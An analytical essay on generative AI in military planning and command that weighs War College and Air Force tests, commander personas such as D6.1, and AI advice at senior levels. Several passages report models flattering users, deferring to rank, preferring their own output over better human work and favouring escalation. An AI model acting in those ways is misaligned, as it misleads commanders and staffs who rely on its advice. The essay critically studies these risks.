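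*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025. On 18 July, officers on a course for the staffs of theatre armies (the army headquarters under combatant commands) played a game about US Army Pacific. At first, the instructors discouraged one team from using AI. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan, running on GPT-4o, for a plan.

The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources, and the players based their thinking on it. About 30 minutes into the game, they realised they could not carry it out. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the delay nearly cost the team the game, and they see it as an example of both automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one hears.

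A staff officer can also forget a resource limit. A headquarters should worry more that half an hour passed without anyone comparing the plan with the list of available forces. An ordinary program could make that comparison in seconds if somebody had entered the limits.

The exercise on 1 July was about national policy. Students on a course for Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and Donovan never raised it. The lead facilitator noticed this and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it became less prominent in the news.

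Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from this that generative AI can only extend patterns in its data, while command requires abductive reasoning, which they define as making inferences about problems without precedent. They argue that no amount of prompting would overcome that limit.

The episode doesn't support so broad a claim. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, but the large amounts of public text used to train the model must have included thousands of discussions of Taiwan and China. A simpler explanation is that Donovan used only the material it was given and nobody asked what the proposals had left out. The students also missed Taiwan, so the exercise doesn't show that people reason better here, only that a staff can't rely on an AI to notice what they have all overlooked.

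The paper describes its evidence as anecdotal. It reports one moment from each exercise, with no comparison group and no count of how often Donovan helped.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run a longer series of tests called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events near Las Vegas, software teams build small tools alongside military crews. In the first, in April 2025, crews worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. A crew may do better the second time from practice, which weakens the comparison.

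The second event, in July 2025, involved choosing the best available weapon for a given target. In the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), officials reported that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is far more than any crew could read.

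A general who took part was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said an algorithm generated ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the algorithm's options were viable. A tool might, for instance, pair a target with a weapon that has an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in the necessary checks.

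The best-known result comes from the third event, in September 2025. Crews from the US, Canada and Britain had to plan whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling, jamming and escorts. Henley reports for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human ones. People took about 19 minutes, and the machines were up to 90 per cent faster. The organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

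The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, and the Air Force did not publish scores for the rest. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but also had to deal with ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew.

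Both sides received about 20 pages of background, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Unlike the best tools, people under stress forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the winning tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A real staff may not have time for that when a crisis starts. People simulated the effects of weather by hand, which made the test easier in the area where the July tools had failed.

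The result is still impressive, because the problem was new to the tools too, and a staff most needs help in an unfamiliar emergency. But the test compared the best software with people at a disadvantage, on a task that suits software. One lieutenant who used the tools described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

Ohlund added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute. If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97 per cent of the time, it would get every step right in about 67 per cent of plans.

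In May 2026 the Air Force began to test such a chain. Tools from different companies identified what could be done about a target, matched weapons to it and generated courses of action. Software from the Air Force's laboratory passed data between them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. The captain was comparing this with the week before, so the team had also gained a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The published accounts don't cover how often an error in one tool spread to the next.

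### The claim of 36 per cent

The most prominent figure for Thunderforge comes from Scale AI's marketing. A sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, offers senior staffs an eBook and promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 per cent. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) gives a fuller version of the claim, that planning teams in independent testing finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality.

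A test with control groups would be better evidence than a demonstration. But the test is credited only to "a leading defense research organization", and the claim doesn't include the number of teams, the scenario or how quality was judged. Until those details are public, the figure is best treated as the company's own claim.

The two versions also differ in an important way, because mission analysis is only part of planning. If it takes a third of the time, cutting that time by 36 per cent shortens the whole process by 12 per cent.

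### Which models and which echelons

The tests are spread unevenly across the chain of command, and several used models that are now old.

| Test | Model | Level of the decisions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, 2024 | Versions of GPT-4 | Tactical | Sound plans within seconds, in a game |
| War College, May 2025 | Donovan, model not named | Theatre army | Weak calculation, geography and memory |
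| War College, 1 July 2025 | Donovan, probably GPT-4o | National policy | Taiwan left out |
| War College, 18 July 2025 | Donovan with GPT-4o | Theatre army | Plan ignored resource limits |
| DASH, September 2025 | Not published | Tactical | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| Staff college, published April 2026 | GPT-4.1 equivalents | Not stated | 60% match with the human brief |
| Thunderforge, claim published autumn 2026 | Not published | Not stated, but sold to combatant commands | Mission analysis 36% faster, according to Scale AI |

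OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By late 2026 its newest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, several generations later. Current models can write and run a program to calculate a movement time, work with maps and other images, and carry out long tasks, so the arithmetic errors at the War College and the missing graphics at the staff college are the failures most likely to have disappeared. A newer model might also have questioned the plan that exceeded the team's resources, if someone had told it the limits.

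Other problems could remain even with a more capable model. A commander still might not know who set the scoring weights, and the plan might still lack a risk assessment if the instructions never mentioned one. A more capable model may also make a flawed plan more persuasive.

The only published scores for the quality of whole courses of action come from the tactical level, partly because tactical answers are easier to mark. An evaluator can look up whether a missile has the range to reach a ship, but not whether a landing on the coast would have ended the war sooner than an attack across the river. A fair test of higher-level advice would need experienced commanders to judge plans without knowing who or what wrote them, and live opponents to fight against those plans in repeated war games.

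The Air Force is moving some way towards harder problems. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that it held another DASH in July 2026, in which teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. Ohlund said in the article that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems in which crews must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. The article describes the tools and the crews' reactions but gives no scores.

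## What do personalised commander tools do, and what can they distort?

Any headquarters can use the planning tools in those tests. Some officers have instead adapted an AI to one commander, in three ways. An adaptive assistant helps the commander and adjusts to him or her, for example by learning which reports a general reads first. When the commander is busy or asleep, the staff can ask a commander persona what he or she would want. An enemy persona imitates an opposing commander so that planners can test their ideas against it.

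In the river operation, the colonel might ask an assistant for the overnight reports on the two crossing sites. The operations officer might ask a persona whether the colonel would accept the riskier northern site, and the intelligence officer might ask an enemy persona when it would commit its reserve. If the assistant misjudges the colonel, the colonel may miss a report, but a persona that makes the same mistake can mislead the whole staff.

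### How developers build them

Developers have four main ways to adapt a language model to a person, and often combine them.

| Method | What the developer does | How to correct it later |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes a description that the model receives with every request, such as "prefers speed to certainty" | Edit the text |
| Retrieved documents | Loads the commander's memos and orders, from which software picks passages that fit each question | Replace the files |
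| Stored memory | Lets the software save notes from past conversations and reuse them | Find and delete the wrong note |
| Further training | Adjusts the model itself, using examples of the commander's decisions | Train it again |

Further training works best with many examples, but a commander makes few big decisions. A US brigade commander usually serves about two years and may never order a river crossing in that time. A persona therefore has to rely heavily on descriptions of the commander.

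Designers of military simulations tried to model individual commanders' decision styles long before language models. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) describes a US simulation of joint warfare in which one program assessed the situation and chose a course of action. A second program biased the choice to fit a commander's leadership style, drawing on Myers-Briggs personality traits. *Capturing A Commander's Decision Making Style* (2017) describes a model of how a naval commander weighs options. Its developers evaluated the model with scenarios in an online naval war game.

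### An ancestor of Siri

The best-tested personalised tool is an adaptive assistant from the 2000s. According to DARPA's *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)*, the programme was meant to speed up decisions at several levels of command and reduce the need for large staffs, so that command posts could be smaller and harder to hit. Parts of it went into Command Post of the Future, the Army's shared map software. The same research led to Siri, a company launched in 2007 that Apple later bought.

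One version of PAL reached US Strategic Command, a very senior headquarters responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Lange, Lai and colleagues (2010), in *SKIPAL*, describe adding PAL to a news and reporting site on the Pentagon's secret network. The site had more than 25,000 users and listed every current item, newest first. PAL tracked what each person read, wrote and bookmarked, and let them vote items up or down. It linked the words in those items with interest or disinterest, then scored each new item between zero and one.

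In April 2008, 16 users marked every item on their daily lists as relevant or irrelevant. Listing the newest items first put relevant ones near the top no more often than chance would. The researchers used these data to choose a better method, and in one week that autumn, relevant items were about ten times as common in the recommended lists as in a random selection. The results changed little from week to week, so they don't show that PAL kept getting better at predicting what its users would find relevant.

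In these tests the user decided what was relevant, so if an officer votes down reports from a quiet border for a year, the software will give a low score to the report that the border is no longer quiet, and its designers will count this as a success. To measure what PAL was missing, the researchers regularly showed each user a single item, and two times in three it was one PAL had not recommended. Making that survey permanent would be an easy way to help keep a general's reading from narrowing.

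Fischer's doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Automated Cognitive Assistants on Situational Awareness*, also tested PAL in a mock brigade headquarters, comparing Command Post of the Future with and without it. Twelve role players, nearly all retired from the Army, formed two small brigade staffs at Fort Leavenworth. In the scenario, they were restoring order in part of Azerbaijan after a war. Each staff planned for a day and ran operations for a day, then did both again. One staff had PAL in the first round and the other had it in the second. During operations, a new event arrived about every four minutes.

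Users taught this PAL routine procedures, such as compiling a report whenever a serious incident occurred, and it made searches of a large intelligence database more precise. It gave no advice on what to do. The aim was to reduce routine work so that staff would understand the situation better.

Because the staffs swapped tools, Fischer could separate the effect of PAL from that of practice. Participants rated their own awareness on a five-point scale where lower was better. The staff that gained PAL in the second round improved by 0.52, from 2.13 to 1.61. The staff that lost PAL still improved by 0.06, from 2.04 to 1.98. The effect of practice is the average of the two changes, 0.29, and the effect of PAL is half the difference between them, 0.23.

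Neither effect was statistically significant. If PAL had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one Fischer found would occur about one time in eight (p = .125). The dissertation's abstract reports p = .057 for PAL, but the results chapter gives that figure for the change between the first and second rounds, which mostly reflects practice.

Other measures tended to favour PAL. Participants averaged 67 points with it and 59 without it on quizzes about the situation, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .062). They submitted incident reports in about nine minutes instead of ten, and expert judges rated the reports slightly higher. In a final survey, 85 per cent of answers favoured PAL, although every question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement comparing it with the older software. Fischer also found that users needed weeks of training to become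 competent. Because the trial had only 12 participants, it is weak evidence of a modest benefit to staff work, and it provides no evidence that PAL improved a commander's decisions.

### D6.1, the colonel's stand-in

The best-documented commander persona belongs to the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, a brigade-sized US Army unit in Germany. Its commander, Colonel Donald Neal, had the radio callsign Dragoon 6, so his executive officer, Major Mike Eads, called the persona D6.1. In *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, Eads (2025) says he built it in ChatGPT and it went into use in February 2025.

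Eads had ChatGPT interview him about the colonel over several sessions totalling about eight hours. He added Neal's written command philosophy, his standards for staff work and a summary of his Myers-Briggs personality test, which classed him as an ISFJ, one of its 16 types. Psychologists have long criticised this test, partly because many people get a different type when they take it again. Eads then corrected the persona as he used it on real staff work.

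The interviews make D6.1 partly a model of how Eads sees Neal. If Eads wrongly believes that Neal dislikes night attacks, the persona will reproduce that error, and other officers will take it for Neal's view. Eads used Neal's documents to limit this problem, but a command philosophy is usually a page or two of general principles, which rarely settle a choice between two crossing sites.

During a command post exercise, D6.1 analysed the higher headquarters' mission and wrote a problem statement, a mission statement and planning guidance. In under 30 seconds, it also produced criteria for comparing courses of action. Those criteria can determine which plan ranks first, as the weights did for the two crossing sites.

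Eads reports that the staff halved the time it spent preparing briefings and nearly halved its planning cycle. But at the same time it stopped making slides and worked directly in Maven, and its sections planned in parallel instead of waiting for one another. Eads also made officers accept a "70%" plan after three hours instead of a 90 per cent plan after six to twelve. He credits parallel planning with halving the cycle, so the savings can't be credited to the persona. D6.1 may have saved some time by giving planners guidance when they would otherwise have waited for Neal, but Eads gives no figure for that.

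He also doesn't report how often D6.1 matched the colonel. He calls its products effective and doctrinally sound, but an ordinary chatbot with an Army manual might also achieve that. To test the persona, Neal could write his own criteria for a dozen missions before seeing anyone else's. An officer who knows Neal well, a chatbot without the persona, and D6.1 would each try to predict them. If D6.1 didn't beat the plain chatbot, the eight hours of interviews added nothing. If it didn't come close to the officer, the staff would do better to ask the officer.

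Eads also proposes enemy personas, built from foreign commanders' speeches, training and wartime decisions. They could help with war-gaming, but generals give speeches to impress an audience, and their wartime decisions may be few and old. A staff that prepares only for the persona's most likely move will be exposed if the real commander acts differently or has just been replaced. It would be safer to play against several versions, one bold, one cautious and one deceptive, and see which of them defeats the plan.

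### Advisers for generals

Officers well above colonel have also tried adaptive assistants. An article in War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, describes an AI adviser that William Barry, a professor at the college, developed over ten years. Barry wrote the article with Blair Wilcox, who later co-wrote the critical studies of Donovan. They say the adviser adjusts to the people and groups it talks to, but they did not model it on a particular commander.

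The adviser took part in a war game with 23 two-star generals, who had to allocate resources in a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. One general asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The adviser answered that it would take about six hours and suggested ways to ease the movement, after which a Marine officer proposed a change to the plan. Barry and Wilcox don't report whether the change improved the plan or whether anyone checked the six-hour figure, which matters because Donovan later made up such times.

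Barry then brought the adviser to a class for 41 hours. After one lesson, it listed three main points. While writing them on the board, the instructor noticed that two principles were missing and a third needed clarifying. War Room presents this as a success for human-machine teamwork, which it was, but only because the instructor knew the subject well enough to see the gaps. The article consists of episodes that the adviser's developer and a colleague chose, and it has no comparison group.

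Major General William "Hank" Taylor is probably the most senior officer to speak publicly about using a chatbot in this way. In October 2025, when he was acting commander of Eighth Army, the US field army in South Korea, he told reporters, "Chat and I are really close lately." He said his headquarters regularly used AI to forecast supply needs and that he was excited about using it for weekly reports and intelligence predictions, according to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*. He also said he was trying to "build models" to help with personal decisions that affect his organisation and its readiness.

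Many people took this to mean a chatbot was helping to command an army. His office later denied it, and in The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, a spokesman said Taylor did not use AI to make personnel, operational or command decisions and had only been exploring the tools. Taylor had tried both public chatbots and models approved by the Army.

No public evidence contradicts the spokesman, and "models" may have meant ways of thinking through a choice. But a general's personal decisions that affect readiness are hard to separate from command decisions. If Taylor asked a chatbot how to handle a difficult subordinate, for example, the advice could have shaped his decision even if he could truthfully say he made it himself.

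### China's simulated commander

*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) presents a "virtual commander", a program designed to imitate how a human thinks and acts. Its purpose is to let plans for joint campaigns be tested without people in the loop, because existing simulators had no program that could make the commander's decisions. The paper's summary describes a framework and several models, but no test results.

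Press reports went further. Chen wrote in the *South China Morning Post* article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the program copies a human commander's experience, personality and flaws. He also wrote that it has "supreme command authority" in large war games but is confined to a laboratory. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* linked the work to planning for conflicts over Taiwan and the South China Sea.

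Supreme authority is less alarming than it sounds, because any program that plays the commander in a simulation has it. The system was also not the first of its kind, since American designers had put a commander with an adjustable leadership style into a joint simulation by 2001. The press account calls for caution too, because Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the same newspaper exaggerated a different Chinese military paper, whose researchers had only typed prompts into commercial chatbots.

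The more realistic danger comes from using such a program to choose plans. If the virtual commander reacts to surprise more calmly than a real general would, the simulation will favour complicated plans that need a calm commander.

### Flattery in two directions

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, argues that chatbots give senior leaders a personal "yes man" at all hours. He cites an extreme case in which ChatGPT praised a user's joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius. OpenAI says it has since modified its models, though Burke thinks other chatbots have the same problem.

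Burke gives several reasons why generals may be especially vulnerable to flattering advice from a chatbot. Subordinates become less candid as an officer rises, and commanders often feel unable to show doubt in front of them. A chatbot gets only the user's side of a dispute, and users can reword a question until they like the answer. Burke also cites an Army War College study that found senior Army leaders less willing than the general population to seek out opposing views. He offers no measurements of how commanders respond to flattering advice, so his argument makes the risk plausible without establishing its size.

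A personalised assistant that remembers which advice a general accepted may learn to offer similar advice. A headquarters could test for deference to rank by submitting the same flawed plan many times, sometimes as the general's own idea and sometimes as a captain's, and checking whether the assistant finds fewer flaws in the general's version.

A commander persona can also flatter the staff. Suppose a planner favours the northern crossing and asks the persona whether the colonel would like it. A model that tends to agree with users will probably say yes in the colonel's style, so the planner's preference will look like the colonel's. This may be harder to notice than ordinary flattery, because the colonel never sees the conversation.

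### Plans written for a replica

Staff officers can consult a persona as often as they like, which encourages them to keep revising a plan until the persona approves it. Suppose a staff drafts 100 plans over a year, of which the real commander would accept 20. The persona approves 90 per cent of the acceptable plans and 20 per cent of the others. It therefore approves 18 acceptable plans and 16 unacceptable ones, so the commander would reject almost half of the plans it approves.

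Rewording a bad plan and resubmitting it makes the replica more likely to pass it at least once. To take invented numbers, if the plan has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time and the tries are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Repeated searching finds the replica's mistakes, just as it finds those of a flawed simulator.

The persona can also screen out plans that the commander would have liked. A colonel who has always attacked head-on might be delighted by a clever feint, but the persona has no record of such a choice and may advise against it, in which case the colonel never sees the plan. If the intelligence, supply and artillery officers all consult the same persona, their advice will also start to agree. The colonel may take this agreement for independent confirmation when it largely reflects his or her own past views.

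Even a perfectly accurate replica wouldn't solve the problem, because a commander needs a staff partly to notice what he or she overlooks. If a colonel habitually forgets fuel, the replica will too. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, imagines an assistant for a battlegroup commander, "Niner+", that would use as much knowledge of the commander as a persona would, but to disagree with him or her. It would train beside the commander for years, learn his or her weaknesses and warn when the tanks were about to outrun their supplies.

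Such an assistant could still distort advice. The essay points out that the commander may have known the battlegroup's intelligence officer for only a few weeks, but Niner+ for years. When the officer and Niner+ disagree about the enemy, the commander may trust the more familiar adviser over the better informed one.

### Old personas and stolen ones

*An Experimental Application of a Trait-Based Personality Model* (2003) notes that the same commander may react differently to similar situations at different times. A colonel who loses half a battalion in the first attempt to cross a river may refuse a risk that he or she would have accepted the day before. A persona built in peacetime will keep recommending that risk until someone updates the persona, and the people who could do that are busy during a battle.

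Replacing an old memo takes minutes, but finding every stored note that reflects it takes longer. If the files contain both old and new guidance, the model may blend them into a position the commander never held. Each answer should therefore show the date of the guidance it is based on, and the persona should stop answering when that guidance expires.

A change of commander is a harder case. If the commander who uses the assistant Niner+ is killed, an essay in The Cove notes, the successor could delete years of its learning in the middle of a battle or keep the dead commander's assistant. A new commander who is unsure of the situation may defer to it, and the essay raises the question of who would then be in command.

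An enemy would also have reason to steal a persona. It can already study a general's speeches and past operations, but a persona would add private guidance, a personality assessment and months of corrections by people who know the general. The enemy could ask it thousands of times which feint would make the general commit the reserve. The persona would be an imperfect copy, however, and a general who learned of the theft could exploit the enemy's reliance on it by acting out of character.

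A stolen persona is probably more useful to an enemy the more senior the commander it imitates. A brigade commander's persona might reveal how one unit will fight for a few days. A combatant commander's might reveal which provocations the commander would ignore and which would prompt a request for wider strikes. An enemy who could alter the persona undetected might gain even more, by making the staff slightly more cautious in every plan.

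The chat logs are a risk even when the tool has no persona. Small Wars Journal warns that conversations on government systems are not private, and that members of the public can request records of them. A general who uses a chatbot to talk through doubts about a deputy or a war plan is creating a record of those doubts.

### Whose guidance is it?

Eads writes that D6.1 supplied initial and updated planning guidance so that the staff never had to wait. He also warns against relying on it without review, but doesn't say whether Neal approved the guidance before planners acted on it. A deputy can issue guidance on the colonel's behalf because the colonel has delegated that authority. Software can't hold command authority, so the persona's guidance is only a prediction of what the colonel will say. It becomes an instruction when the colonel or another officer with the authority adopts it.

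Defenders of personas can reply that staffs already work from predictions about their commander. Officers spend months learning how a new commander likes to fight, and they share tips about what the commander will reject. A newly arrived captain has little to go on, and even experienced planners guess wrong. Eads argues that a persona helps a staff align with the commander's intent sooner without replacing the staff's own thinking. Unlike tips passed on by word of mouth, a persona can also put these guesses in writing, where the commander can read and correct them.

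This is a good reason to have a persona, but not to obey it. A major who says "I think the colonel will want the southern site" is obviously guessing, and colleagues can ask why the major thinks so. The major also knows when a question is serious enough to wake the colonel. D6.1's answers sound like the colonel whether they draw on a relevant memo or no evidence.

The safest use of the persona is therefore to predict what the commander would question, not whether he or she would approve. If it predicts that the colonel will ask about fuel, the staff checks the fuel, and a wrong prediction wastes only a few minutes. If it wrongly predicts that the colonel will accept heavy losses at the northern site, the staff may spend its three hours on a plan that the colonel would have rejected immediately. Only the colonel can decide how many soldiers to risk, and the staff could learn that decision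 in a short conversation at the start.

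## Does AI advice suit senior decisions better or worse than junior ones?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction from judgement in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). Prediction fills in missing information from the data at hand, such as the likely position of an unseen artillery battery, while judgement sets the value of each possible outcome. How many soldiers to risk in crossing a river is a question of judgement, because a commander who knew everything about the river would still have to decide whether the far bank was worth 200 lives.

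Machine learning has made prediction easier. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect this to increase the demand for judgement, because somebody has to decide what to do about each prediction. They add that commercial AI depends on good data and clear judgement, both of which may be scarce in war. They conclude that relying on AI will make people more important in war.

Prediction and judgement do not divide neatly between junior and senior decisions. If junior decisions were mostly prediction and senior ones mostly judgement, AI advice would belong at the bottom of the hierarchy.

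### The case for keeping AI low

Senior decisions have few precedents. Armies have made many river crossings, and brigades practise them, but the US has not made a large opposed landing since Inchon in 1950, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a full-scale war. The historian Lawrence Freedman studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. Wilcox and Metcalf cite his finding as a reason to distrust software that depends on patterns.

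The lack of precedents is also a reason to distrust generals' judgment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable only in fairly regular environments where the expert has had plenty of practice and feedback. If Freedman is right, a general's memories of earlier wars are a poor guide too. The lack of precedents makes senior decisions hard for both people and AI, so it doesn't establish that AI is worse at them.

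Feedback on senior decisions is slow and ambiguous. An artillery officer can see where a shell lands within about a minute. A combatant commander who moves ships to deter a hostile neighbour from joining a war may never learn whether the move worked, because the neighbour may never have meant to join. This makes it hard to train a model on the results of such decisions or to judge its advice. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal story about officials who fed data on the Vietnam War into a computer and asked when the US would win. They came back after the weekend to find a card that read, "You won in 1965." American officials did track the war with figures such as enemy dead, and those figures looked encouraging for years.

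Leaders also disagree about what they want. The brigade has orders to cross the river, but the head of government has to weigh rescuing an ally against the risk of a wider war, and cabinet members may disagree about both. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI is of little help in setting a war's aims and limits, which depend on political preferences and moral values. A model will usually recommend an option anyway, weighing competing goals according to its training and instructions, and in some simulated crises that weighting has favoured escalation. If a cabinet asks for the best option without defining "best", it may therefore adopt a goal that none of its members chose.

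The last premise is that opponents adapt. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. This happens at every level. Drone crews and the people jamming them, for example, change frequencies all the time. But a hostile government has more ways to do it than a hostile battalion. It can spread disinformation, divide an alliance or drag out a war it expected to win quickly. The review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* adds that adversaries may manipulate information to exploit people's trust in machines.

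Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgement:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

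Strategy falls in the category least suited to AI, which supports the case for keeping AI advice at lower ranks. But the other categories don't correspond to rank. Targeting is often a junior officer's job, and it falls in a risky category. A defence minister who asks how many missiles the country has left is asking a logistics question, which falls in the safest category. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect AI to require more judgement from junior soldiers, whose actions can have political consequences far beyond the battlefield.

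### Can AI deal with the unprecedented?

Hunter and Bowen make a much stronger objection in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023). They argue that machine learning relies on inductive logic, which generalises from past cases, while war requires abductive logic, which works back from a surprising fact to its best explanation. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues 'Abductive' Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) gives the example of an analyst trying to infer an adversary's intentions from unusual troop movements detected by satellite. In Hunter and Bowen's view, more data and computing power won't help, because one kind of logic can't substitute for the other.

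They apply this argument to both tactical and strategic command. If they are right, the army should keep AI out of the brigade commander's decisions as well as the president's. Barry and Wilcox, who wrote about the AI adviser for generals, draw on this argument but distinguish between levels. In Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, they argue that officers must not let a machine lead their thinking at the strategic level, and should allow it at lower levels only by deliberate choice.

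The word "abductive" covers two different abilities. A mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects a loose exhaust pipe is reasoning abductively, drawing on hundreds of earlier rattles. Wilcox and Metcalf use the word only for problems without precedent, where they think the design of generative AI inhibits novel recommendations.

The claim that these models can't produce anything new is wrong, as their results in mathematics show. An open problem has no solution in the training data, yet OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had already helped to solve mathematical problems that had long been open. The model also scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. A defender of Wilcox and Metcalf could reply that it only combined known methods in new ways, but human mathematicians and generals do much of their work like that.

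Hunter and Bowen also argue from undecidability, which they call the biggest hurdle for AI in command. A class of problems is undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering contains such problems, so no program can always work out who will win. Real war is messier than a card game. But the proof rules out only a perfect player, and a general just needs a better plan than the enemy's. Nobody has shown that people can solve every case either.

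The results in mathematics still don't carry over easily to war. A mathematician, or a proof-checking program, can check a proof line by line. A model can therefore try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes, and its developers can train it on problems with known answers. AI could well invent a campaign plan that no general has thought of, but no staff could check the plan the way a mathematician checks a proof.

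### Work without an answer key

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. That is their interpretation of the field, but the research group Epoch AI has measured something close to it by giving models its own employees' work.

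*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's tasks include planning research projects and graphic design. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A headquarters that chose between them by that index would have missed a large difference. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They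 also preferred their own output to better work by people. A staff should consider this bias before asking a model to compare a course of action it wrote with one from the planning cell.

Comparing research reports with military campaigns could mislead in either direction. Epoch's graders knew what good work looked like, but a plan for an unprecedented war would be harder to judge. On the other hand, Epoch compared the models with the standard it sets for competent employees, and a division's five-person planning cell in its third day without sleep might not meet its own usual standard. The limit is also moving, since Anthropic's newest model scored 17 points higher in November than its predecessor had in October.

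### The case for going high

Even a mediocre AI adviser could improve on some strategic decisions, because human leaders make terrible mistakes without one. The US invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because its government wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia's leaders expected Ukraine to collapse within days.

Simple statistical models have also beaten experts in a long line of research. In *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, Jason Collins quotes a summary of one finding, that experts improve when they can see a model's answer but the model does better still on its own. He also quotes advice to "keep score" of how often people and algorithms are right, and to let people override the algorithm only if their overrides help.

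This evidence comes mainly from decisions that people make repeatedly, such as medical diagnoses. Presidents start too few wars for anyone to measure how well they make that decision. But a senior decision usually rests on smaller predictions, which a headquarters can score. Before a crisis, officers and software could each record the chance that the neighbour will call up its reserves this month, or the number of missiles the next week of fighting will use. After a few hundred of these forecasts, the commander would know which source to trust on which subject.

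It's less clear that AI would have prevented the famous mistakes. A model given the same faulty intelligence on Iraq as the White House might well have reached the same conclusion with more confidence. It would have been more useful for finding reports that contradicted that conclusion. No commander can read everything that reaches a large headquarters, so software that finds the one dissenting report lets the commander read and judge it.

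Senior leaders also tend to have longer to check AI advice. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review, describes strategic decisions as having a high but not imminent impact. In the river operation, the combatant command might have two weeks to check the AI's assumptions about the coastal landing. The brigade has minutes once the shooting starts, so a junior officer may have to act on the AI's advice without checking it.

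Having more time to check advice is probably the best argument for using AI at senior levels, but time only helps if the advice can be checked. In two weeks, a commander's staff can count landing craft but can't find out whether the enemy's leader would respond to a landing with a nuclear weapon, and two years might not be enough either. A head of government who receives a missile warning may have neither the time nor the means to check it.

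### Advice that nobody can explain

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) make the boldest case for AI advice at senior levels. Hill is a professor at the Army War College, and Blair is an officer at Army Cyber Command. They argue that war is becoming so fast and complex that advanced AI should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels. They also argue that the AI's best advice may be impossible to explain.

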